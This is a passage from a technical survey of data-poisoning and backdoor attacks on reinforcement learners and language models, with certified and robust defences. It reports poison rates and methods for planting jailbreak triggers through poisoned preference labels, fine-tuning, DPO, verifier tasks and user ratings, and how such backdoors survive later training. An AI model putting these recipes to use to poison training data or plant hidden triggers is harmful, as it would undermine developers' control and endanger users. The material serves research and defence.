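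The certificate is usually smallest in states where the policies disagree and a single bad action can do serious harm, which Wu and colleagues call bottleneck states. In the video game Pong, for example, the player may lose the point by moving the wrong way just before the ball arrives. To make decisions in these states more robust, Wu and colleagues also tried adding up the votes from several recent steps.

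Suppose the vote is 27 to 23 in a bottleneck state and was 45 to 5 for the same action in each of the three states before it. The current vote alone withstands at most two changed policies. The combined vote is 162 to 38, and one changed policy can narrow the gap by at most eight, so the combined vote withstands at least 15. But if a pedestrian has just appeared, the earlier votes for driving on can outvote the policies that now vote to brake, and the certificate then protects the wrong action.

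Wu and colleagues saw this trade-off when they tested three standard learning algorithms on two Atari games, Breakout and Freeway (a game about crossing a busy road), and on Highway, a motorway driving simulator. Combining votes over time gave stronger certificates in Freeway, where the best action often stays the same from step to step. In Breakout and Highway, where the best action changes more often, voting on each state separately was often better. The Freeway policies tolerated the most poisoning. Training more policies generally strengthened the certificates.

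### Certificates for total reward

If poisoning changes one action, the agent may reach states that the clean policy never visited. Certificates for the states in a clean run therefore don't directly show how bad the outcome could be. Wu and colleagues search for the worst case as follows:

1. Start with the run that the voting policy produces without further poisoning.
2. Increase the poison budget until some action along the way could change.
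3. Follow every action that the attacker could cause, and every new state that results.
4. Record the lowest total reward among all these runs, then increase the budget again.

That lowest reward is a certificate for the budget, but the search can grow very quickly. If an attacker can choose between two actions at each of ten steps, there may be 1,024 possible runs, and with 30 steps there may be more than a billion. When votes combine several steps, finding the exact set of actions an attacker could cause is NP-complete, which means no fast general method is known. The search then uses a larger set that is certain to include all of those actions. This keeps the certificate valid but can make it lower than necessary.

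The search requires a limited list of possible actions and assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, so it doesn't cover a motorway where other drivers behave unpredictably. Liu and colleagues removed both restrictions by using differential privacy instead of voting. They train several policies with random noise and certify the average total reward over the training noise and the environment's randomness.

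Suppose that total rewards lie between 0 and b, and that the policies' average reward on clean data is J. If the privacy guarantee for the whole poison budget has parameters ε′ and δ, the average after poisoning is at least

e^(−ε′) × (J − bδ)

With b = 100, J = 80, ε′ = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, the certified average is 48.5. If the budget is larger and ε′ rises to 1, the certified average falls to 29.4. The noise can protect either whole trajectories or single transitions, depending on which the developer expects an attacker to change.

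Liu and colleagues report that their method limits the drop in performance to 50 per cent with up to 7 per cent of the training data poisoned, compared with 0.008 per cent for COPA, and that its certificates are five times as large. However, the two kinds of reward certificate guarantee different things. COPA's applies to one run in a predictable environment, whereas the newer one applies to the average reward across runs. An average of 48.5 could include occasional disastrous runs, so a developer who needs to exclude a particular dangerous action also needs a certificate for individual states. Liu and colleagues provide these too, but they hold only with high probability.

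A certificate against 7 per cent poisoning is consistent with the 20-record example, where poisoning 0.2 per cent of the records was enough to hide the best action, because the certificate compares the poisoned policy with one trained on clean data by the same method, not with the best possible policy. As with the certified spam filter and its lottery messages, if a policy is certain to keep half of its reward after any 700 of the 10,000 records change, at most half of that reward can have depended on the 20 storeroom records.

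### Rewards that an agent reads while in use

All of these defences assume that learning ends when the developer stops adjusting the parameters. In-context reinforcement learning uses a trained transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that chooses each action based on a record of its recent states, actions and rewards. The transformer can adapt to a new task without changing any parameters. False rewards in this record can mislead it in much the same way as poisoned training data, even if all its training data was clean.

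Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, study an attacker who can replace the reward the agent sees with probability ε at each step. The attacker changes only the observed reward, but aims to lower the true reward the agent earns. As a defence, they train the agent, a transformer, against simulated attackers, one for each practice task. The attackers learn to lower the agent's true reward, with a penalty for changes that exceed a budget, while the agent learns to predict the best action from a record containing the corrupted rewards.

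In bandit tasks, where the agent repeatedly chooses among the same few options, the trained transformer did significantly better under a learned attack than standard algorithms, including some designed for corrupted rewards. Sasnauskas and colleagues also report that the defence generalises to attackers that adapt to the agent's past behaviour and to tasks with several states. The defence has no proven limit on regret, unlike the method of Lykouris and colleagues. It also requires practice tasks in which the developer can obtain clean rewards and already knows the best action or a nearly optimal one.

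## Poisoned feedback in the training of language models

In the last stages of training, a language model usually gets its rewards from a reward model or a verifier. Unlike the attacker who edited the rewards in the warehouse robot's log, an outsider can't edit these rewards directly, but may be able to supply the comparisons that train the reward model or the tasks that the verifier scores.

### What a flipped comparison does to a reward model

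Developers usually assume that people prefer response A to response B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function and r is the reward model's score. Suppose annotators compare a refusal with a harmful answer 100 times and prefer the refusal 90 times. The loss is lowest when σ of the score gap is 0.9, which means a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2. If an attacker flips ten of those 90 labels, the gap falls to ln 4, or about 1.4, and the refusal still scores higher. The attacker would have to flip more than 40 labels to reverse the ranking.

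A trigger makes the attack much cheaper because, like the made-up word in the spam filter, it appears in no honest data.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an attacker who works as an annotator, writes harmful prompts containing a trigger, and marks the more harmful of the model's two responses as better. They simulated the attack on a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons, in which annotators had chosen the less harmful of two responses.

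Poisoning 0.5 per cent of the dataset, or 212 comparisons, was enough to mislead a reward model with 7 billion parameters. When the trigger was present, the share of test pairs in which the model scored the safer response higher fell from 73 to 43 per cent, and to 28 per cent when 5 per cent of the dataset was poisoned. Without the trigger, the share stayed at about 74 per cent.

### Why the policy must find the rewarded behaviour

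During reinforcement learning, the language model (the policy) writes the responses, and the poisoned reward model only scores them. The policy therefore can't receive the false reward for a harmful answer unless it sometimes writes one.

Suppose the policy complies with a triggered harmful request with probability p and otherwise refuses, and the reward model scores compliance higher by g. If training follows the gradient of the expected reward, the log-odds of complying rise at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)g. With g = 2, this product is 0.5 when p = 0.5 but only 0.002 when p = 0.001. Even that small average depends on rare cases in which the policy complies. At p = 0.001, a policy that answers 212 poisoned prompts once each will comply 0.2 times on average, so it will probably never receive the false reward.

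The penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model also hinders the attacker. If β is the strength of this penalty and g is how much higher the reward model scores complying than refusing, the best possible policy multiplies the fine-tuned model's odds of complying by e^(g/β). With β = 0.3 and a starting probability of one in a thousand, a gap of 1 raises the probability of compliance to only 2.7 per cent, while a gap of 2 raises it to 44 per cent. The attacker therefore needs a reward model that scores compliance above refusal by a wide margin. Rando and Tramèr found that this margin grew with the share of poisoned comparisons.

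They trained policies with 7 and 13 billion parameters using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. At both sizes, the backdoor appeared only when the attacker had poisoned about 5 per cent of the comparisons, ten times the rate that had misled the reward model. It then worked on harmful requests about topics the poisoned examples hadn't covered. A rate of 3 per cent was enough if PPO went through the prompts twice, or if the attacker poisoned only prompts about murder. However, the murder backdoor had little effect on other topics.

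Rando and Tramèr thought 5 per cent was probably too much for a real attacker to poison. However, their attacker had to use existing responses from other models, while someone labelling live output could choose prompts that suit the model under attack. But the experiment also helped the attacker by assuming that nobody checks the labels and that developers reuse the same prompts for the reward model and the policy.

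### Poison in successive stages

An attacker could also solve the policy's search problem by planting the behaviour earlier. Sanderson and colleagues tested this on open models, using Llama 3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3. They first used the fine-tuning backdoor described above, which made models comply with harmful requests containing the trigger, then applied preference training on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons.

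When the comparisons were clean, the attack success rate fell to nearly zero at every model size. Poisoning 5 per cent of the reward model's data but not the fine-tuning data also had no meaningful effect after PPO. With both poisoned, the attack succeeded on the three larger models. It failed on the smallest, which had 1.7 billion parameters, even when 10 per cent of the reward model's data was poisoned.

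The formula above suggests that the combination works because fine-tuning poison makes p large for triggered prompts, so the policy receives the false reward from the start. Rando and Tramèr's main experiments probably benefited from the same effect, because they also used the poisoned comparisons during fine-tuning. The researchers state that the attack also works with clean fine-tuning data, which conflicts with Sanderson and colleagues' result at 5 per cent. The two studies used different models and training settings, either of which could explain the difference.

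Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor planted during fine-tuning but doesn't eliminate it. Their two-stage experiment doesn't establish this, because the backdoor was still active when PPO began and the poisoned reward model may have only preserved it. Their three-stage test added a round of clean preference training between the poisoned fine-tuning and the poisoned PPO. The poisoned reward model then did not restore the backdoor, which suggests the clean round had removed most of it.

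The two poisoned datasets also had to share a trigger. When separate attackers used different triggers, the fine-tuning trigger had little effect after preference training. The combined attack therefore requires one attacker with access to both datasets, or two who coordinate. A developer who buys fine-tuning examples and comparisons from the same supplier is more exposed to this attack than one who uses unrelated suppliers.

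### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) was easier to poison than PPO. It trains the policy on the two responses in each pair, so the policy doesn't have to write the harmful one itself. The loss on a pair is

−log σ(β[m(better) − m(worse)])

where m is the logarithm of how many times more probable a response has become since fine-tuning. At the start of training, m is zero for both responses and the gradient with respect to the gap in their log-probabilities has size β/2. It has this size even if the policy would have written the falsely preferred response only once in a million attempts.

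The table gives Sanderson and colleagues' results for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, which had resisted the attack through PPO.

| Refusal examples poisoned in fine-tuning | Comparisons poisoned in DPO | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues treat the second and third rows as equal budgets of 1.5 per cent, but the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes. About 22 of the 4,500 refusal examples make up 0.5 per cent. If the comparisons were the same 42,500 that Rando and Tramèr used, 1 per cent is about 425, so the split attack needed about 450 poisoned examples, compared with about 640 for the attack on DPO alone. The advantage of splitting the poison therefore looks larger when measured in examples than in percentages.

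Simple filters may not protect against poisoned feedback. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which reviews research on backdoors, describes work in which basic anomaly detection failed to stop poisoning of the data used for direct preference optimization (DPO).

### Poisoned tasks and an honest verifier

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for training with a verifier, has the model write several responses to each task and reinforces those that score better than the others. Sanderson and colleagues argue that GRPO is essentially robust to preference poisoning because it uses no outside preference labels.

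Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, nevertheless used this kind of training to plant a backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests. Their attacker can't change the verifier or the model's responses but can add tasks to the training set, for instance by publishing a contaminated dataset that a developer downloads. A verifier can check the final answer correctly without checking the rest of the response. This result is compatible with the earlier claim, which concerns preference labels rather than tasks.

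The attacker added 200 tasks to 8,000 mathematics problems, 10,000 programming problems or 13,000 science questions. The table gives the results for mathematics.

| Model | Attack success, clean training | Attack success, poisoned training | Maths score, clean training | Maths score, poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.5% | 74.4% | 62.1 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.6% | 67.1% | 64.7 | 65.0 |
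| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.2% | 64.3% | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 25.7% | 73.2% | 21.3 | 21.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.7% | 75.7% | 37.9 | 38.1 |

Safety scores without the trigger also hardly changed. The policy still had to find the harmful behaviour by itself, but Guo and colleagues observed that safety-trained models occasionally give harmful answers when sampled many times. Reinforcement learning can amplify these rare answers if they are rewarded.

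The success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned tasks and changed little with the size of the clean dataset. Rando and Tramèr had concluded that the percentage matters more than the number for PPO, because two passes at 3 per cent poison produced a weaker backdoor than one pass at 5 per cent. But repeating the same poisoned prompts isn't equivalent to adding new ones, and they didn't vary the size of the dataset, so their test can't separate the effect of the number from that of the percentage.

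On three public collections of harmful requests, the poisoned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful answers to 59 to 72 per cent of requests when the trigger was present. The original model answered 18 to 31 per cent with the same trigger, so the trigger text was already a weak jailbreak. A stronger existing jailbreak worked on 62 to 84 per cent of requests to the original model. An attacker who only wanted harmful answers from this model would therefore have gained little from the backdoor alone, although combining it with the stronger jailbreak raised the rate to 72 to 96 per cent.

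Guo and colleagues also compared training methods. Supervised fine-tuning needed only about 50 poisoned examples for a similar effect, while training with a reward model was the hardest to poison. But the fine-tuning backdoor generalised less well. In a 3-billion-parameter model with 200 poisoned examples, it succeeded on 79 per cent of requests like those in training but only 39 per cent of requests from unfamiliar categories. The verifier backdoor succeeded on 69 per cent of familiar requests and 82 per cent of unfamiliar ones. Two defences designed for backdoors reduced the fine-tuning attack's success rate to below 30 per cent but left the verifier attack's at 57 to 61 per cent.

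Despite these figures, a filter built for this attack could still work. The triggers are long instructions, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge are easier to detect than the short phrases that work in fine-tuning.

### Ratings from ordinary users

If a developer trains on users' upvotes and downvotes, an attacker may be able to poison the feedback without working as an annotator. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied a user who can choose prompts and rate responses but can't write them. They cite OpenAI's account of excessive flattery in GPT-4o as an example of a provider training on such feedback.

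In simulations, they trained the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr on 2,000 rated responses, 10 per cent of them from the attacker. The attacker had prompted the model in ways that sometimes produced a false statement, and upvoted it when it appeared. One false statement was about an animal that doesn't exist. When a test question offered a true and a false statement about the animal, the trained model chose the false one 65 per cent of the time, up from 5 per cent before training. Its score on a general knowledge test did not fall meaningfully.

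For false financial news, the model chose the false option 34 per cent of the time before the attack and 73 per cent of the time with 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the ordinary ratings hardly counteract the poisoned ones because the ordinary ratings concern other subjects.

The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. After training on up to 5,000 ratings, up to 40 per cent of them poisoned, it didn't repeat the invented facts or the false news. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, 16 per cent of its answers contained the attacker's claim. Insecure programming habits were easier to plant, and appeared in 60 per cent of solutions after training on the original 2,000 ratings. The model probably knew the insecure pattern already and only had to prefer it, whereas it had to learn the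 invented facts.

Most of these experiments used an algorithm that learns from individual upvotes and downvotes. Hillel and colleagues describe the results with DPO as comparable, but they report an effect of only 11 per cent on the two-option questions and 5 per cent in open-ended answers. The study shows that a user can influence a small model through ratings alone, but not that anyone has done this to a deployed chatbot. Providers may limit the number of ratings per account or filter ratings before training.

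### Why some backdoors survive later training

Clean preference training almost completely removed Sanderson and colleagues' fine-tuning backdoor, but it hardly weakened the pretraining backdoor in the largest model from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Other experiments suggest that a backdoor's durability depends at least as much on the type of behaviour it triggers as on how early the model learned it.

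In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted four behaviours in models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters by poisoning 0.1 per cent of their pretraining text. They then trained the models on clean helpfulness and safety data, using supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Three of the behaviours survived, but complying with harmful requests did not. Producing gibberish survived even when only 0.001 per cent of the text was poisoned.

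| Poisoned stage | Planted behaviour | Result after clean later training |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (Sanderson and colleagues) | Complying with harmful requests | Nearly gone |
| Pretraining (Zhang and colleagues) | Complying with harmful requests | Did not persist |
| Pretraining (Zhang and colleagues) | Gibberish, revealing the prompt, false beliefs | Persisted |
| Pretraining (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*) | Running an attacker's command | Persisted in the larger models |

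In this table, the only behaviour that clean training removed was the one that safety training directly opposes. The agent study even took its clean comparisons from the same Anthropic collection as Sanderson and colleagues. Training on those comparisons makes a model refuse harmful requests, but it does not discourage the model from running a particular command during an innocent task. Souly and colleagues provide further evidence that targeted training works. In their experiments, 50 to 100 alignment examples greatly weakened a backdoor, and in some settings such training brought the success rate close to zero even when the poison had come from pretraining.

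The amount of poison may also matter. Sanderson and colleagues' fine-tuning attack used about 90 poisoned examples, while the agent study used about 100 million poisoned tokens. The backdoors in the *Sleeper Agents* study resisted supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, according to the TrojAI report. Zhang and colleagues point out that those backdoors came from fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, so planting a backdoor late in training doesn't make it fragile.

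None of these experiments planted the same behaviour at both stages, with the same trigger and amount of poison, before applying the same clean training. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much the stage itself contributes. A developer can reasonably expect safety training to weaken a backdoor that disables refusals, but not to remove one that it doesn't address.

### Preference training that tolerates flipped labels

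A defender can limit how much flipped labels affect preference training itself, instead of relying on later training. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) presents a version of DPO with a worst-case guarantee against an attacker who flips at most K labels. The defender has to know an upper limit on K but doesn't need any trusted data.

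The proof covers log-linear policies, in which a fixed list of features describes each response and training adjusts only the weights on those features. For such a policy, flipping a pair's label changes the pair's gradient by β times the difference between the two responses' features, whatever the current weights. The size of this change, called the pair's impact score, is the same whichever response the label favours, so an attacker can't hide a pair by flipping its label.

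The defence deletes the K pairs with the highest impact scores and trains on the rest, without identifying which labels are false. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 pairs have an impact score of 2 and the rest have a score of 0.2. In ordinary DPO, an attacker who flips the labels of the 100 high-impact pairs can change the average gradient by up to 100 × 2 / 10,000 = 0.02. If the defender deletes those pairs, flipping 100 of the remaining 9,900 can change it by at most about 0.002.

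But deleting the pairs also changes the gradient when nobody has attacked. Yang and colleagues' formula, using only the impact scores, limits this change to (100 × 0.2 + 100 × 2) / 10,000 = 0.022. The total guarantee is therefore about 0.024, which is worse than the 0.02 for ordinary DPO. The same problem arises beyond this example, because the limit on the change from deletion always includes the damage that the attacker could have done to the deleted pairs. The actual change can be much smaller if training on those pairs would have had roughly the same effect as training on the others, and deletion improves the worst case only then.

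If training stays within a bounded region, the limit on the gradient also limits how far the final policy can be from one trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels. This second limit applies to every prompt, so in principle it covers Rando and Tramèr's annotator, who writes a prompt containing the trigger and falsifies only the label. But it can be very loose when the loss is nearly flat in some direction, because a small change in the gradient can then move the weights a long way. Adding a penalty on large weight changes tightens the limit but pulls the policy away from what it would have learned from clean data.

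Yang and colleagues tested the method on 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset, after flipping 30 per cent of the labels. They measured how far each policy's choices diverged from those of a policy trained on clean labels. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the highest impact, deletion reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. This case favours the defence most, because the defence deletes exactly the pairs that the attacker flipped. Against an attack that steered the policy towards a chosen target, the divergence was 0.118 with deletion and the movement penalty combined, and 0.130 with the penalty alone.

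At lower attack rates, the defence sometimes did more harm than the attack. The guarantee fails if the defender sets K too low, but setting it too high discards more honest comparisons. The discarded comparisons are those whose two responses differ most by the chosen features, so they may include rare cases that the policy can't learn from the remaining comparisons.

The main experiments used a fixed set of 384 text features instead of training a language model, and the tests beyond log-linear policies covered only small networks. Training a full language model also changes its features, so the impact scores the defender calculated beforehand may become inaccurate.

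## Outlier handling in reinforcement learning compared with adversarial security

Most reinforcement-learning systems already include several steps for handling extreme data, which engineers added mainly to keep training stable or to cope with noisy sensors. These steps limit each record or update individually, so an attacker can often stay within the limits by spreading the attack across many records or updates.

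### The standard steps

| Step | Purpose | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Reward clipping | Makes tasks with very different reward scales comparable | The reward in one record |
| Advantage normalisation | Keeps updates at a similar size from task to task | The weight of one attempt within its group |
| Gradient clipping | Prevents a rare, huge gradient from ruining training | The length of one update |
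| Limit on policy change | Prevents the policy from changing too much on the same data | The change in an action's probability in one update |
| Dropping odd trajectories | Removes runs with many faulty readings | The share of suspicious states in one run |
| Anomaly detection for states | Finds sensor noise and unfamiliar inputs | How unusual one accepted state can look |

None of these steps limits how many poisoned points an attacker can supply, or prevents the points from all pushing in the same direction.

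Reward clipping replaces any reward outside a fixed range with the nearest value inside it. An attempt's advantage is how much better it did than expected, and normalisation puts advantages on a common scale. Differentially private training clips each example's gradient, but developers usually clip only the average gradient of a batch, which gives little protection against a bad example. Suppose 99 honest examples each have a gradient of 1 and a poisoned one has a gradient of −1,000. The average is −9.01, and clipping it to length 1 gives −1, so the update goes in the wrong direction. Clipping each gradient to length 1 before averaging gives 0.98.

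PPO limits policy changes using the ratio of an action's new probability to its probability when the data was collected. Once this ratio leaves a set range, moving it further doesn't improve the objective. Guo and colleagues used a range of 0.8 to 1.2 to prevent entropy collapse, in which a model's responses lose their variety. But changes can accumulate over many updates. An action whose probability starts at 0.001 and grows by a factor of 1.2 with each update passes 0.5 after 35 updates.

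*On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021) argues that PPO's clips work by offsetting heavy-tailed gradients, in which extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. These tails grow heavier as training continues on data from an earlier version of the policy. An extreme gradient in PPO can therefore arise without a bad record.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an anomaly detector for agents that play Atari games. For each action, it estimates the mean and covariance of the policy's internal features in the states where the agent takes that action. It measures how far a new state's features are from the nearest mean, giving more weight to directions in which the features normally vary little. If the features follow a bell curve, the usual threshold flags about 5 per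 cent of normal states. During training, the researchers discarded a trajectory if the detector flagged half of its states.

The detector is designed to detect random noise, inputs altered to mislead the policy, and screens from other games. It examines only states, so it can't detect a false reward recorded in an ordinary state.

### One success in eight attempts

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task. A verifier gives one attempt a score of 1 and the others 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. GRPO, the algorithm that Guo and colleagues used, subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation:

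- the success gets a weight of (1 − 0.125)/0.33 = 2.65
- each failure gets a weight of (0 − 0.125)/0.33 = −0.38

If four of the eight attempts had succeeded, each success would have had a weight of only 1. Normalisation therefore amplifies a rare success, which is useful when the model has found a solution it seldom finds. The largest weight in a group of n attempts is √(n − 1), so a single success among 64 attempts would have a weight of 7.94.

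Clipping rewards to the range from 0 to 1 changes nothing here, because every score is already in that range. The weights are the same whether the success is real or false, as when an attacker plants a task that rewards the wrong behaviour. Without the false success, all eight scores would be equal, so the group would have no effect on training. Guo and colleagues' poisoned tasks worked under this kind of training, with eight attempts per task and the usual limit on policy change.

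Clipping helps if a false reward is very large. Suppose one attempt has a false score of 1,000, another has a genuine score of 1 and the other six have 0. After normalisation, the false success has a weight of 2.65, but the genuine one has −0.38, almost the same as a failure. If the developer first clips the scores to a maximum of 1, both successes get a weight of 1.73, so the genuine success is now rewarded, but the false one is rewarded equally.

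### How outlier handling differs from security

Like outlier removal in general, these steps assume that nobody chose the errors. Ordinary sensor noise mostly cancels out in a large dataset, so limiting the size of each reading is enough to handle the occasional extreme one. But an attacker can choose errors that all have the same sign, which do not cancel out.

Developers of ordinary systems also judge a method by its average performance. Zhang and colleagues designed a version of their detector to resist contamination in its own training data, and tested it on 36 combinations of game and outlier type. Half of the test states were outliers, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The detector's accuracy averaged 90 per cent, but it was only 46 per cent when the detector had to recognise Space Invaders screens as foreign to another game, Asterix. The average is a useful guide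 to how the detector will handle varied, accidental faults, but the 46 per cent matters more for security because an attacker can choose the type of input that the detector handles worst.

An attacker can also adapt to the defence. Two earlier backdoor attacks, TrojDRL and SleeperNets, gave an agent rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5 in the game Q*bert, where genuine rewards lie between 0 and 1. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024) point out in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* that a program that flags impossible rewards would detect both attacks without false alarms. They then developed an attack that keeps every reward within the permitted range and also alters states and actions in the stored records. It succeeded 100 per cent of the time in several environments and had little effect on the agent's ordinary performance.

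The Atari detector was tested on inputs computed to mislead the policy, but these weren't adjusted to evade the detector as well. Its designers also kept the first half of training free of outliers so that the detector could learn from clean data, an advantage a real defender has only if the attack starts late.

Limits on individual points don't prevent many false points from having a large combined effect. Suppose one action has 1,000 genuine records with an average reward of 0.2, and another action has an average reward of 0.3. If a faulty sensor adds one reward of 1,000, the first action's average rises to 1.2, but clipping the false reward to 1 brings it back to 0.2. If an attacker instead adds 200 false rewards of 1, all within the limit, the average rises to 0.33 and the worse action looks better. Distance filters fail in high dimensions for a similar reason.

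False alarms often do more harm in reinforcement learning than in sensor monitoring. If a filter rejects a good temperature reading, another will arrive soon. But a robot that reaches an unexplored part of the warehouse records mostly unfamiliar states, so a detector is especially likely to discard that run. Zhang and colleagues warn that a detector can delete informative clean data and make the final policy worse. To reduce such errors, they trained a second detector on the flagged states. If the two disagreed about a state, the system decided at random.

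More robust averaging has the same problem. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* proposes replacing PPO's clips with a geometric median of means, which averages the gradients in separate blocks and finds a central value among the block averages. Suppose we apply this method to the rewards from 1,000 attempts, split into 100 blocks of ten, and an attacker turns 30 failures into false successes. At most 30 blocks are affected, so if there are no other successes, the median of the block averages is still zero. But 30 genuine successes would also leave the median at zero, so the method can protect the learner from rare false successes only by discarding rare true ones too.

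### An attack that concentrates on surprising records

Qiu and colleagues tested how much an attacker gains by spreading changes unevenly over an offline dataset. They capped the sum of the squared changes across all records, so the attacker could make a few large changes or many small ones. The attack makes larger changes to records with a larger temporal-difference error, the gap between a state-action pair's current estimated value and the value implied by the recorded reward and next state.

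They attacked four offline learning algorithms on the simulated walking robot mentioned earlier. The table gives the average scores from five training runs at the budget where the attack did the most damage.

| Algorithm | Clean data | Random noise | Targeted changes with a fixed size limit | Uneven budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 3,718 | 3,152 | 929 | 681 |
| BCQ | 2,984 | 2,751 | 652 | 522 |
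| BEAR | 2,763 | 2,526 | 565 | 411 |
| IQL | 1,779 | 1,746 | 1,291 | 1,197 |

The fixed-size attack also selected records with large errors, so most of the damage came from choosing which records to change and in which direction. Spreading the budget unevenly added a smaller amount of damage, but it did more damage than the fixed-size attack in 27 of the 28 comparisons across seven budget settings. The results depended heavily on the setting, and CQL's loss ranged from 28 to 82 per cent.

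The choice of algorithm also mattered. IQL lost at most 33 per cent of its score, while the other three algorithms lost more than 80 per cent in the worst case. But IQL had by far the lowest score on clean data, so it outperformed the others only under the stronger attacks.

Qiu and colleagues claim in their abstract that the changes evade statistical and spectral defences, but they report no detection experiments. Their scores are therefore evidence of damage only to undefended learners. A defender could try giving less weight to records with large temporal-difference errors, but a real discovery also produces a large error. When a robot first finds the valuable parcel in the distant storeroom, the recorded reward is far from its estimate.

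### An attack on a robot's world model

Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, tested an attack against detection and trimming. They attacked agents that plan with a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The agent uses it to predict the results of many action sequences, then takes the first action of the best one. A small error in the model can therefore lead the agent to choose a bad plan.

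In the main experiments, the developer trained the world model on a million clean steps, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 new ones. The attacker could change the recorded next state in up to 500 of these, but not the starting states, actions or rewards. The attacker knew the model's parameters and could collect clean data from the same environment. The aim was to lower the agent's total reward while keeping the poisoned records about as predictable as clean ones.

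The table gives average total rewards over ten training runs for six of the twelve tasks.

| Task | Clean data | Random changes | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walking | 868 | 826 | 775 |
| Dog running | 637 | 607 | 478 |
| Cheetah running | 838 | 830 | 806 |
| Hand twirling a pen | 3,574 | 3,024 | 2,771 |
| Robot arm playing football | 1,724 | 1,711 | 1,479 |
| Robot arm pushing an object | 1,784 | 1,476 | 1,641 |

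The targeted attack lowered the reward by 4 to 25 per cent across all twelve tasks, but random changes did more damage in the pushing task. Hu and colleagues chose settings that favoured stealth over damage, and the attack was stronger when they relaxed those settings.

The first defence was a detector that looks for poisoned trajectories before training. It compares each recorded next state with the prediction of a clean world model and adds up the excess error along the trajectory. The total can reveal a series of small deviations that a test of single records would miss. In the pushing task, the detector flagged 40 per cent of poisoned trajectories when the attacker made little effort to hide, compared with 6 per cent of clean ones. At the setting used for the main results, it flagged only 8 per cent of poisoned trajectories. In the walking task, at a similar setting, it flagged one clean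 trajectory and one poisoned one, but there were only ten of each.

Trimming, which here meant training only on the 80 per cent of records with the lowest prediction errors, made the damage worse. In a walking test with a less cautious attack, the agent's total reward was 521 without trimming and 183 with it. Hu and colleagues suspect that the attack caused trimming to remove clean records. If all 1,000 deleted records were clean, the poisoned share would rise only from 10 to 12.5 per cent, so losing particularly useful clean records may have mattered more than the higher poisoned share. The rewards varied so much between episodes that the size of the effect is uncertain.

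More clean data reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. In the same walking task, the total reward was 866 on clean data, 521 with 500 poisoned records among 5,000, and 679 with 500 among 25,000. With 250 poisoned records among 5,000, it was 739. So 500 poisoned records did more damage at 2 per cent of the data than 250 did at 5 per cent. These figures come from single training runs, so they are only weak evidence that the number of poisoned records matters as well as their share.

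The attack didn't require full knowledge of the model. In a preliminary test, the researchers prepared the poison using a model trained on one task and applied it to a different model trained on several. The second model's reward in the football task fell from 1,380 to 1,115. A version of the attack that kept consecutive records consistent also worked, but less well.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that none of their defences adapted to the attack and that a stronger detector might succeed. Operators could also monitor the agent after training. In the pushing task, the world model's relative prediction error during use rose from 8 to 17 per cent after the attack. An operator might notice this, but the agent could already have done harm by then.

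### Which attacks ordinary handling stops

Checking that rewards fall within the possible range takes almost no computation and defeats attacks that need rewards outside it. Rathbun and colleagues illustrate why clipping rewards can be effective with an agent that can either stop immediately for no reward or continue and receive a reward of 1 at every later step. With a discount of 0.9 per step, continuing is worth 9. If an attacker can change only the reward for stopping, and clipping limits that reward to 1, the attacker can't make stopping the better choice. Without clipping, any false reward above 9 would be enough.

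This protection depends on how much the agent gains by acting correctly. If continuing were worth only 0.8, a false reward of 1 for stopping would reverse the choice. It also fails if the attacker can change other parts of the records, as in Rathbun and colleagues' own attack.

Experiments with larger false rewards also support clipping. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, introduced the filtered policy gradient method and the reversed-reward attack that Zhu describes. They compared the method with TRPO, an older relative of PPO, again corrupting 1 per cent of the runs but varying the size of the false rewards. On a simulated humanoid, TRPO learned almost as well as on clean data when the attacker multiplied the rewards by −1, −2 or −4. At −64, TRPO failed completely on all six tasks tested.

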